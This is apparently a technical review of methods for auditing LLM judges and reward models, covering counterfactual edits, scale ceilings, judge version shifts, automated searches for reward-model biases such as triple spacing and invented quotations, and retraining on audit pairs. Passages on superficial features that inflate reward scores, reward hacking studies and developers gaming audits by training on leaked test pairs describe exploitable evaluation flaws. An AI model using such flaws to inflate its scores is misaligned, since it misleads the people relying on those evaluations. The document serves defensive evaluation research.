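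Some older judges depend far more on order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that a panel of open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 reversed 55.4% of its choices when the two answers swapped places. Random inconsistency cannot explain this rate, because a judge that picks answer A with probability p each time, regardless of order, reverses its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

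### A wording effect that came from the applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the instructions for rating job applications. With one rewording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, a far larger gap than any in the main study.

The cause was the way the researchers had assigned names. In the main study, every application appeared under every name. The rewording test used a smaller selection, and the schedule for dealing out names shared a common factor with the number of applications. Each application therefore kept receiving names from the same part of the list, and Black names landed on weaker applications more often. The average ratings show the problem:

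| Instruction | Applications given Black names | Applications given White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |
| Reworded | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |

The gap already existed under the original instruction, so the new wording barely changed it. The −0.32 came from a regression that removed only part of the difference between the applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two wordings on the same applications, the effect was −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that each application had an equal number from every group, and the effect was +0.01.

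An auditor can make the same mistake by testing a random-looking subset of a balanced design, or by discarding failed edits when they are more common in one group. Comparing the average scores of the unedited items in each group would reveal the mistake.

### When scores reach the end of the scale

A rating scale can create an effect by cutting off high scores. Suppose a judge adds half a point to confident answers, correct or not, on a five-point scale that allows decimals.

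| Answer | Score when hedged | Score the judge would give when confident | Recorded score when confident | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | +0.2 |

The judge treats both answers alike, but the recorded effects differ by 0.3 points. An auditor would mistakenly conclude that the judge rewards confidence more when the answer is wrong. This is called a ceiling effect, and it is a particular problem for tests that compare an edit's effect on good and bad answers, because the good answers start near the top of the scale.

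Language-model judges are prone to ceiling effects. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that their ratings bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. Yes/no verdicts have the same problem. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted every candidate, so no disparity could appear.

The simplest check is to count how many scores are already at the limit, or to repeat the analysis without them. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that, away from the ceiling, a low earlier score still reduced grades by 0.23 points on average. Another option is a Tobit model, which treats a recorded 5 as "5 or more" and estimates how far the hidden scores moved. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written scenarios about policy risks, used one on survey answers. In the experiment where the scenarios pushed more people to the top rating, the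 Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The model has to assume how the hidden scores are distributed, because the auditor cannot observe them.

Auditors can also avoid assuming that the points on a rating scale are evenly spaced. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) measures the change in the share of responses at or above each category. For pass/fail verdicts, the conclusion can depend on whether the auditor compares percentages or odds. For example, an edit might raise the pass rate from 50% to 60% for weak answers and from 90% to 93.1% for strong ones. The increase in percentage points is about three times as large for weak answers, but the odds of passing rise by a factor of 1.5 for both. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend models based on odds for some outcomes of this kind. Neither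 measure is always right, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

Evaluators can also use the same scale differently. *CoMPASS* (2026) compares test and control conversations to measure how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment. One judge gave the controls an average score of 0.29. A second judge rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21 for the controls, which left less room between them and the test conversations. In one set of 24 tests, 22 were significant with the first judge but only 12 with the second, and some effects changed direction. The judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

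The numbers on a rating scale can also affect the result. *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, a 2026 study of five models, changed the scale's format, range or sign and found that about 20% of texts moved to a different category. Detailed rubrics did not reduce the problem. An auditor who uses different scales for the original and edited versions could therefore mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the edit.

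### When the evaluator changes during a study

A company can replace a model while an audit is under way. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much this can matter by having 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays did not change, but newer versions gave different average scores:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
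|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If an auditor graded the original essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the edited ones with Sonnet 4.6, any harmless edit would seem to lower the score by about 133 points. Grading both versions of each pair with the same model prevents this. But if the model changes halfway through the pairs, the audit averages the edit's effects on two evaluators, so the auditor should report the two effects separately.

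A judge's correlation with human grades does not measure how harsh the judge is. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average. The judges all ran on one hosting service, so the shifts could come partly from the service's software.

Sunkavalli also regraded 12 fixed essays at intervals to detect changes in the judges. During the study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4, and the next round of regrading detected this. To detect a subtler change, an auditor can grade a set of fixed items, called anchors, with both versions of the judge. Twenty anchor essays would have been enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly found that about 24 varied anchors were enough unless the change was close to the threshold for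 concern. It also found that reading a judge's explanations is a poor substitute for grading anchors. The newer Qwen judge listed 0.77 more defects per proposal than the older one, but its overall assessments were more positive.

Human-graded anchor essays can also help correct a shift. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 of these essays reduced the false drop of 133 points to 0.1 on average, although a single calibration was typically off by about 7 points.

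A judge's tools can change even if the model does not. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the citation judge's tools worked differently at different stages of the study. When the researchers later regraded 500 citations with identical prompts, about 16–17% of the verdicts changed, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The comparison would have been biased if verdicts had changed more often in some experimental conditions than in others. The researchers found no evidence of this, but with only about 62 citations per condition in each period, they could have missed a moderate difference.

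## How are flaws found when nobody has named the feature?

Every audit described so far varies a feature that someone chose, such as length or an author's name, so it can't reveal a reaction to anything else. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose and test the features instead. They found a flaw that few people would have thought to test. Skywork-V2-8B, which then topped a standard benchmark for reward models, gave many answers a higher score when they had three spaces between words instead of one.

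### Flaws that appear only in combination

A list can include the right features and still miss a flaw if the auditor varies them one at a time. Suppose a judge adds two points only when an answer is confidently worded and also contains a citation:

| | Hedged wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 5 | 5 |
| Citation | 5 | 7 |

An auditor who starts with the hedged, uncited answer and changes one feature at a time gets a score of 5 every time and concludes that neither feature matters. The score rises to 7 only when both features change, which exposes the flaw. The interaction is 7 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 2 points.

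Testing combinations of edits takes many more calls than testing edits one at a time. The 23 edits in MAWILE's catalogue form 253 pairs, and each pair requires four versions of every item instead of two. If all the noise comes from random variation between calls, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many calls as detecting a single effect of the same size.

A feature can also interact with the subject of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested triple spacing on 20 topics, including these:

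| Topic of the prompt | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Opinions on politics | +1.39 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The average across all 20 topics is only +0.07, so an audit that mixed them equally would have found almost nothing. The same reward model strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore search each topic separately.

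### How an automated search works

Most automated searches follow the same steps:

1. A language model proposes features that might affect the verdict.
2. Another model edits items to add or remove each feature.
3. The evaluator grades both versions of a few items, and the search drops features that look unpromising.
4. The remaining features go through a test on a larger sample.

The searches differ mainly in what the proposing model sees. Wang and colleagues had six open models answer each prompt, then showed the proposer several answers with their scores. The proposer looked for features more common in the high-scoring answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the proposer two answers to the same prompt, one scored higher than the other. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the proposer sees only the inputs, not the tested model's decisions. *BiasScope* (2026), a search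 for biases in language-model judges, starts from a library of known biases and expands it.

Showing the proposer real answers focuses the search, but the proposer can then miss features that those answers lack. Wang and colleagues planted preferences in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that open with a word like "Sure". The proposer was most likely to name the preferred feature when only some of the sampled answers had it.

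Varying the proposals lets the search reach features that its samples don't contain. The search that led to triple spacing started with a typo in a single answer. The typo led the proposer to suggest "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered scores by 0.40 points on average when added. A model then suggested repeated words, which lowered scores by 0.76, and after that extra spacing, which raised them by 0.91. Triple spacing was the next variation.

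The search also needs a way to decide which preferences are flaws. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and counted a preference as a bias only if the reward model favoured the feature and the judge disfavoured it. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised its reward-model score by about 0.9 points, but the judge showed no preference, so this didn't count as a bias. The search would miss any flaw that the judge shares with the reward model.

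### What the searches found in reward models

Wang and colleagues' search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these on new prompts, with three different models making the edits. For ten candidates, the reward model's preference and the judge's opposition were both statistically significant.

On political questions, triple spacing raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model made the edit, but the judge preferred the spaced version in only 2% of pairs. This result is unusually easy to interpret because the edit doesn't change the words.

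Another of the ten concerned invented evidence. When a question was about an event that never happened, adding a made-up quotation from a named official or agency raised the answer's score by 1.1 to 1.3 points. In one example, the original answer refused in one sentence to discuss a newspaper's publication history, and the edit added a denial from an invented editor called Jane Doe. The researchers then tested invented details in general, which raised scores by 2.5 points.

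The evidence that the reward model favors invented content is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Many of the published examples add a sentence to a very short refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Almost any addition to a bare refusal may raise the score. A placebo edit that added a true sentence of the same length would test this, but the study did not include one.

He and colleagues test each proposed feature by checking that adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and that removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. They also use the results to train the proposer. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this training raised the share of proposals that passed both checks from 36–40% to 43–45%. More than half of the trained proposer's explanations are therefore still wrong, or at least unconfirmed. Passing is also fairly weak evidence,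 because a feature would pass both checks about a quarter of the time if the edits moved scores up or down at random.

The team then applied the method to 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering the proposals with counterfactual tests and grouping similar ones, they identified six possible flaws. The reward model seemed to favour:

- padding that restates the answer
- polished or technical language
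- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related uses that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording, such as "You should expect" instead of "You can expect"
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Auditors already test for padding and confidence, but repeated details and unrequested uses are less obvious. The last preference may not be a flaw. In He and colleagues' example, the user asks what accuracy to expect from a model that should score around 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs. An answer of "68–72%" would be better than "around 70%". Their edit instead adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest features for an audit, but not to measure how much each one matters across a wider range of responses.

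### A search of hiring, lending and admissions decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* applied automated discovery to decisions about people instead of grades for AI outputs. Seven models each made yes/no decisions on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. OpenAI's o3 model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed 647 features in total. The researchers removed duplicates and features whose edits changed too much else, leaving 321.

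They were looking for influences that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. If a model's reasoning cited a feature in more than 30% of the cases where editing that feature changed the decision, they dropped the feature for that model. This filter removed some of the largest effects. In one test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, but the filter removed this effect because the model's reasoning cited location. An auditor of a language-model judge would probably want to keep such cases, since a judge that rewards an irrelevant feature is flawed even if its reasoning mentions the feature.

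Testing started with about 200 inputs and roughly doubled the sample at each stage. A feature could pass early only with very strong evidence. After a fraction *t* of the data, the rule was:

required z = final threshold / √t

For example, with 80 features and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 6.84 standard errors after a quarter of the data and 3.42 at the end. The search also dropped any feature with less than a 1% estimated chance of reaching significance. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

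The search narrowed the features for GPT-4.1's hiring decisions as follows:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start of testing | | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 often cited the feature before any edits | 14 | 76 |
| It often cited the feature when an edit changed its decision | 45 | 31 |
| The feature had little chance of reaching significance | 24 | 7 |
| The final result was not significant | 1 | 6 |

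Across all models and tasks, the search detected 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. Few were surprising, since 46 of them involved gender, race, ethnicity or religion. The other six involved good English and a formal tone in loan applications, and knowledge of Spanish in hiring. Protected attributes may be so common partly because the instructions to o3 gave them as an example of what to look for. The total counts different ways of signalling the same feature separately. For instance, GPT-4.1's six hiring biases were three versions of gender and three of race.

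A single search can miss a bias. The researchers ran the loan search five times with Gemma 3 12B as the decision-maker. The search found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English four times, but a preference for minority applicants only twice. In another check, they secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, and the search found 34 of 40 such biases. That test was fairly easy because the researchers told the model to always approve one group and always reject another, a far stronger bias than a 3-point preference.

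### How a flagged effect can have an interval that includes zero

The study's 95% intervals don't account for the pairing, and only 35 of the 52 exclude zero. The other 17 biases are less doubtful than this suggests, because the test that flagged all 52 used the pairing and was much stricter than the usual 5% standard.

Suppose a model approves 500 of 1,000 loan applications, and an edit raises this to 530. The edit turns 35 rejections into approvals and 5 approvals into rejections. For those 40 changes, McNemar's test gives:

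z = (35 − 5) / √40 = 4.7

That is well above the 3.42 needed with 80 features. Treating the two sets of decisions as unrelated gives an interval of −1.4 to +7.4 points, while using the pairing narrows it to between 1.8 and 4.2 points.

The study's strongest result also has a wider published interval than its p-value implies. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority ethnicity instead of a majority one. The published interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points, but the p-value, which is below one in a trillion, implies a paired interval of about 4.4 to 7.6.

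### Why large effects shrink on retesting

A search keeps the features with the largest measured effects. Some of those effects are large partly by chance, so they tend to be smaller when measured on new data.

Suppose an edit has a true effect of 2 points, the standard error is 1 point, and the search flags only estimates above 3.42 points. The search will flag this edit about 8% of the time. When it does, the estimate will average about 3.9 points, nearly twice the true effect. Retests on new items will average 2 points. An auditor who planned the retest around an estimate of 3.9 points would use only about a quarter of the pairs needed.

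*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes its effects as lower bounds because its strict tests suppress borderline results. Strict tests do reduce the number of biases found, but the biases that pass tend to look larger than they are. This exaggeration is probably negligible for Claude's 6-point preference, which was far above the threshold, and larger for biases that only just passed.

Searching many features can also produce an apparent effect by chance. Wang and colleagues' method tests about 320 features per topic. If none had a real effect and the results were independent, the largest measured effect would still average about 2.9 standard errors above zero. Repeating the analysis on the same items would reproduce the same chance results, so the auditor needs new items to confirm the finding. Wang and colleagues used one set of prompts for the search, another to choose 17 candidates, and a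 third for the final test. Ten candidates passed the final test, which also used a stricter threshold, so luck in the earlier stages does not explain the whole drop.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the proposer never saw the models' decisions, so it could not have picked features to fit chance patterns in them. But the researchers estimated the size of each effect from the same decisions they had used to flag it, which exaggerates the flagged effects. They would have needed another set of applications to avoid this.

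New items are not enough if the same model makes the edits. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini for editing during the search, then added two other models for the later tests. On the final prompts, the 17 features had these average effects:

| Model making the edits | Average effect of the 17 features | Effect of long bullet points in TikTok ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +2.0 | +6.4 |
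| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.8 | +1.0 |

GPT-5 mini may simply have added the features more strongly. But a search that selects features by their effect under one editor also selects for that editor's unintended changes, which will recur however many new items are tested. The confirmation sample therefore needs both new items and at least one editor that the search did not use.

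## Does training on audit pairs repair an evaluator?

After an audit exposes a flaw, the developer can use the same kind of edit to create training pairs, label the version with the unwanted feature "worse", and retrain the evaluator on these pairs. This method is called counterfactual data augmentation. Researchers had earlier used it on text classifiers and to reduce gender bias in language models.

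Retraining usually lowers the failure rate on edits like those in the training data. This doesn't necessarily make the evaluator a better judge.

### What the added pairs teach

An evaluator can stop failing on the new pairs by ignoring the feature, by penalising it, or by recognising the wording of the edits. Suppose an evaluator adds a point to any long answer, and its developer retrains it on answers that one language model has padded. The table shows how the retrained evaluator might score four versions of an answer that deserves 6 points.

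| Version of the answer | Before retraining | Ignores length | Penalises length | Recognises the rewriter's padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short original | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Padded by the rewriter used in training | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded by a person | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Lengthened with detail worth one point | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

All three evaluators would pass an audit that uses the original rewriter, but only the one that ignores length is repaired. Testing with padding written by a person exposes the evaluator that recognises the rewriter, and adding useful detail to a response exposes the one that penalises length, because it gives no credit for the improvement.

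The choice of training pairs affects whether the evaluator learns that a feature is bad or that it is irrelevant. If the feature appears only in the losing responses, the data imply that it is bad. To teach that it is irrelevant, the developer can add it to winning responses equally often, or train the evaluator to give the same score to a response with and without the feature. If one language model writes all the edits, the phrases it uses most often also become clues to the losing response.

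Penalties seem to occur in practice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits RewardBench pairs by whether the better response is longer or shorter. Two existing corrections for length bias often improved accuracy when the better response was shorter, but reduced it when the better response was longer.

### Retraining against five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their four reward models after auditing them for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took pairs from the models' original training data in which neither response had it, and used GPT-4o to add it to the worse response. They left the better response unchanged and labelled it as preferred over the edited one. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

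On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
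| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The intervals are probably too wide, because they ignore the pairing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The original audit had shown that the models favoured neither feature more often than people did, so training them to disfavour both left them below the human rate. A developer could have left these features out of the retraining.

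Training seems to have taught the models to penalize length more than to judge it well. They chose the longer version 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3 points. If every changed preference went from the longer version to the shorter one, about 9 points of the switches agreed with the human majority and 6 went against it. A model that had learned to tell padding from useful detail would have made few switches against the majority, although the human labels for length were noisy enough to explain some of them.

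GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits, using the same instructions for adding a feature. The prompts were different, so the results show that the correction extends to new items, but not that it extends to jargon or vagueness from another writer.

One difference between the training and test sets makes the test somewhat stronger. In training, GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing response, so a model could have learned to penalise GPT-4o's general style. That would not have helped in testing, where GPT-4o had rewritten both versions. A model could still have passed by detecting how GPT-4o responds to a particular instruction, such as the one to make an answer more technical.

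Average RewardBench scores barely changed, which suggests that retraining did little general damage. But Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of RewardBench pairs, so an evaluator that learned to penalize length during retraining could gain points on the benchmark that offset losses elsewhere.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, close to the reductions from training on each bias separately. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 points on average.

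### Measuring an earlier repair again

The measure used to check a repair can also exaggerate it. NCSOFT released OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. A simple comparison of long and short answers suggested a large improvement. When Reber and colleagues measured both models with RATE, their double-rewriting method, the improvement was smaller. They also suggest that OffsetBias may have acquired a penalty on complexity.

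These two findings may be connected. Suppose long answers score 1.0 point higher than short ones, with 0.4 points due to length and 0.6 to greater complexity. If retraining changes these contributions to 0.3 and −0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.2. A developer using the simple comparison would conclude that retraining had removed 0.8 points of length bias, when the effect of length had fallen by only 0.1.

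A separate audit tested the same two models on other edits. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measured how far ten kinds of edit reduce a reward model's confidence that the better response is better. They divided the average fall in confidence by its standard deviation, so larger positive numbers mean more harm. Here are six of the ten results on chat prompts:

| Edit | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
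|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Responses with more structure | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Synonyms in responses | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Responses in another language | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 0.07 | 0.25 |

OffsetBias did better on the edits that made responses longer or more structured, but slightly worse on the other four. The study's significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.09 for each figure, so chance could explain any one of these differences. Overall, the results don't suggest that correcting one set of biases made the model more robust to unrelated edits.

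### Training on paraphrases

Other researchers have tried to teach reward models that wording is irrelevant, without penalising any feature. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training response and added a term to the training objective:

loss = (score of original − human score)² + α × (score of original − score of paraphrase)²

The first part of the objective trains the model to match human scores. The second penalises any difference between its scores for the original and the paraphrase, and α sets the strength of this penalty. The objective does not specify that either text is better.

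They tested the result on reWordBench, which applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Some are paraphrases by the same language model, while others are quite different, such as adding quotation marks, misspelling words or renaming the variables in a program. The table compares how often a standard reward model and the one trained on paraphrases prefer the better response.

| Subset | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on transformed items | Loss from paraphrases (points) | Loss from other edits (points) |
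|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The last column shows smaller losses on edits that were absent from training, which Wu and colleagues present as evidence that the training generalises. But part of the apparent gain comes from lower accuracy on the original items. On ordinary chat, the overall loss shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. About 4.3 points of that 7.4-point reduction came from higher accuracy on transformed items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety, accuracy fell on both, and the model looks more robust only because accuracy fell further on the originals.

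Accuracy on transformed items rose by 3 to 4 points on the other three subsets, so there was probably some real transfer. Oddly, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing barely changed on difficult chat and grew slightly on reasoning, even though paraphrasing was the only edit in the training data.

Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on transformed items the better guide to quality because RewardBench contains clues that a model can exploit. In its maths items, the correct answer is always in a box and the incorrect one always follows an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats reduced one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the accuracy lost on original items may therefore come from relying less on such clues, but the study doesn't measure how much.

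### Training on failures that a search finds

A developer can also search for training examples without naming a feature. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), starts with a language model that writes good responses. At each step, it picks one of the most likely next words that gets a low score from the reward model, while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a bad score. Another language model, trained to write bad responses, supplies bad responses with good scores.

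REFORM adds the responses that the reward model misranks to the training data, with corrected labels. These labels depend on the writing models, so if the "good" writer produces a bad response, REFORM trains the reward model to prefer it.

Pathmanathan and Huang generated these examples for 5% of the training pairs in two safety datasets. They then had Llama 3 70B edit the test responses in four ways: adding unnecessary length, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these edits reduced accuracy less for the retrained models than for ordinary ones. The retrained models also held up better than models trained with RRM, an existing method that creates extra pairs from the dataset's own responses. RRM used about seven times as much data. However, results for the capitalisation edits were slightly worse after retraining.

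This is a harder test than the one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because a different language model wrote the test edits and the search had not targeted any of the four features. Accuracy on unedited responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (3 fewer correct answers out of 512) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (9 fewer). Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the method makes a reward model universally robust.

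He et al. retrained three reward models using the suspected flaws that RewardExplainer had found, such as padding and unrequested uses. GPT-4o added a flaw to the worse response in ordinary preference pairs, and a filter removed pairs where the flaw was missing or the better response was no longer better. As a control, they retrained each model on the same amount of general preference data. The table gives the scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models.

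| Reward model | Before retraining | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

FsfairX improved by 7.6 points with the targeted data and by 4.6 points in the control, which used only general data. The targeted data added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, it added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their retrained models only with the originals, so extra training of any kind might explain part of their improvement too.

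The gains on JudgeBiasBench are more independent evidence than those on RewardHackBench, because a separate team built JudgeBiasBench, while two of the RewardExplainer researchers also worked on RewardHackBench. Several of the suspected flaws concern style, such as polished language and forceful wording, but training on the targeted data did no better than training on general data in RewardHackBench's style category for any of the three models. The models' scores on JudgeBench, which measures general ability, changed by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points.

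### Three levels of held-out test

Good results on familiar edits may not carry over to others. An auditor can measure how far a repair extends with three sets of test pairs, each less like the training data than the last:

- **New items.** The same rewriter and instructions produce edits of prompts and responses that were not in the training data.
- **New ways of producing the feature.** Another language model, a fixed rule or a human editor makes the same kind of change.
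- **New features.** The edits change something that training never covered. These are held-out perturbations.

An evaluator that fails on new items has probably memorised its training examples. One that does well on new items but fails when another writer adds the same feature has learned the first writer's habits. Failing only on new features is less serious, since the developer may have wanted to correct only one bias.

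Bharadwaj and colleagues tested new items. Wu and colleagues tested new features as well, as did Pathmanathan and Huang. None of these studies trained an evaluator on one rewriter's version of a feature and tested it on another rewriter's version. The benchmarks that He and colleagues used may include some of the trained flaws in other writers' words, but the scores combine those flaws with others.

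Suppose a judge wrongly prefers padded answers in 40% of pairs, whether rewriter A or B did the padding. The developer retrains it on pairs padded by A, then tests it on new answers.

| Who padded the answers | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter A | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| Rewriter B | 40% | 36% | 4 points |

Only an eighth of the improvement (4/32) carried over to the new rewriter, B, so the judge mostly learned to recognise A's padding. If a tenth of the padded answers in use resemble A's and the rest resemble B's, the judge will fail on about 33% of them (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 36%), whereas an audit that used only A would have given a failure rate of 8%.

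The auditor needs to know how often the judge failed on each rewriter's pairs before retraining. If the judge had failed on only 20% of B's pairs, a rate of 36% afterwards would mean that retraining had made the judge worse on them.

B's edits also need checking. If B's "padding" adds useful information in 30% of pairs, even a perfect judge would appear to fail 30% of the time. Training could then lower the failure rate by at most 10 points, from 40% to 30%, so the fall to 36% would be 4 points of a possible 10, a much better result than 4 of 40.

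With 200 pairs from each rewriter, the difference between the 32-point and 4-point reductions would be clear, but the 4-point reduction might not be distinguishable from zero. If 10% of B's pairs changed from failure to success and 6% changed the other way, detecting that reduction would take about 780 pairs, according to the sample-size formula for paired verdicts.

To test transfer to new features, an auditor with five features can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each feature has been the one left out. This is expensive, so it is tempting to infer transfer from evaluators that already exist. Zang and colleagues compared how much 26 reward models suffered from noise in the prompt, such as typing errors and random web links, with how much they suffered from changes to the responses, such as synonyms and extra length. The rank correlation between the two was:

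| Domain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety, harmful requests the model should refuse | 0.90 |
| Code | 0.70 |
| Safety, requests the model should accept | 0.65 |
| Chat | 0.47 |
| Maths | 0.38 (not significant) |

A model's robustness to one group of edits therefore predicts its robustness to the other well in some domains and poorly in others. The figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The 95% interval for chat runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, and it should probably be wider because several of the models come from the same families.

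Even a high correlation would not show that training on one kind of edit protects against another. Some models may resist both kinds because they are larger or had better training data, and adding audit pairs to a model's training set would not give it those advantages. Only an experiment that retrains a model on edits to some features and tests it on edits to others can show whether the protection transfers.

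### Should auditors publish their test pairs?

Publishing test pairs lets other researchers check whether supposedly harmless edits changed the meaning, and compare methods on the same material. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare three ways of training reward models, starting from several base models.

The drawback of publishing audit pairs is that developers can train on them. He et al. included the pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* in the data that trained RewardExplainer's proposer. They rightly tested the repaired reward models on other benchmarks, because the published pairs had already influenced the search for flaws.

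Scores on a public test can also become inflated without anyone training on it, if developers use the test to choose between versions. Suppose a developer retrains an evaluator in 20 ways, and every version has a true failure rate of 30%. On 200 public pairs, each measured failure rate has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to fail only about 24% of the time. Wu and colleagues point to a similar problem in other fields, where many leading models scored lower on newly collected versions of well-known maths or image benchmarks.

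Keeping some audit pairs private stops an evaluator from passing by memorising them. But if the auditor made those pairs with a published method, a developer who knows the rewriter and its instructions can generate unlimited training pairs of the same kind. The auditor therefore needs to build the private set with undisclosed rewriters and, preferably, undisclosed features.

Private pairs eventually stop being private. When an auditor tests a judge that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every pair. Repeated scores also leak information about the pairs, because the developer can keep whichever changes improve the scores.

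A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to publish one set of audit pairs in full, with the human checks of its edits, and keep a second set private for a limited number of tests. Independent reviewers can check the private edits under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then reports the change in failure rate on both sets and publishes the private set once a new one replaces it.
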